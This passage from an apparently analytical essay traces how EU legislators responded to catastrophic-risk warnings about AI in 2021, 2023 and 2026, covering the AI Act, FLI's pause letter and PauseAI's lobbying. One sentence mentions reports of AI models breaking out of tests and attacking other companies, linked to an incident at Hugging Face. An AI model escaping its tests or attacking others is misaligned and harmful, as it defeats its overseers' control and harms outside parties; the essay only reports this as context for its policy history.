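In both states, legislators kept the language of catastrophe and gave up the strictest duty attached to it. The EU ended up with a vaguer term and a more powerful regulator. The choice of terms can't explain all of this difference, and an American bill that used the term "systemic risk" might have met the same opposition. Much of the AI industry is in California, whose governor had reason to worry that companies would leave, while most companies with systemic-risk duties under the AI Act are foreign. The EU could also draw on enforcement powers already in its product and platform laws.

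### Why 2026 is a poor guide to 2021

When Brakel and Uuk started work in Brussels, ChatGPT's release was more than a year away, and they had no incident like the one at Hugging Face to cite. Anyone who predicted that AI models would break out of tests and attack other companies was asking legislators to trust a theory. By October 2026, Lagodinsky could cite reports that this had happened.

The people giving the warnings had also changed. Bricmont told PauseAI's meeting that "the wake-up call is coming from CEOs themselves", and von der Leyen relied on the same executives in September. In 2021 the warnings had come mostly from researchers and small non-profits. This change may have influenced MEPs in 2026 as much as the content of the warnings did.

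Agreeing with a warning was also easier in 2026 because the AI Act was already in force and PauseAI was asking for political support, not for wording that MEPs would have to defend in a trilogue. A non-binding call for a treaty imposes no costs on European companies and doesn't need the Council's agreement. Outside events also affect such calls. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Brussels renewed its push for a global pact in November partly because the US midterm elections had weakened Trump.

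Better evidence comes from April 2023, when the Act was still under negotiation. A group of Members of the European Parliament (2023) responded to FLI's public call for a pause in training. They disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements" but supported its core message that powerful AI needed significant political attention, and they promised to write rules for it into the Act. Two months later Parliament adopted Article 28b.

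The MEPs' response to the pause letter suggests that speaking openly of catastrophe would not have ruined the advocates' chances, at least by 2023. The MEPs ignored the demand for a pause and disliked some of the language, but they still wanted to act. By then, however, ChatGPT had already alarmed them, and Parliament was working on a draft for general-purpose AI. FLI had also been offering legislators wording for such rules in its position papers since the previous year. If the letter had arrived in 2021, before ChatGPT or the draft articles existed, the same MEPs might have agreed that the subject deserved attention but had no text to vote on.
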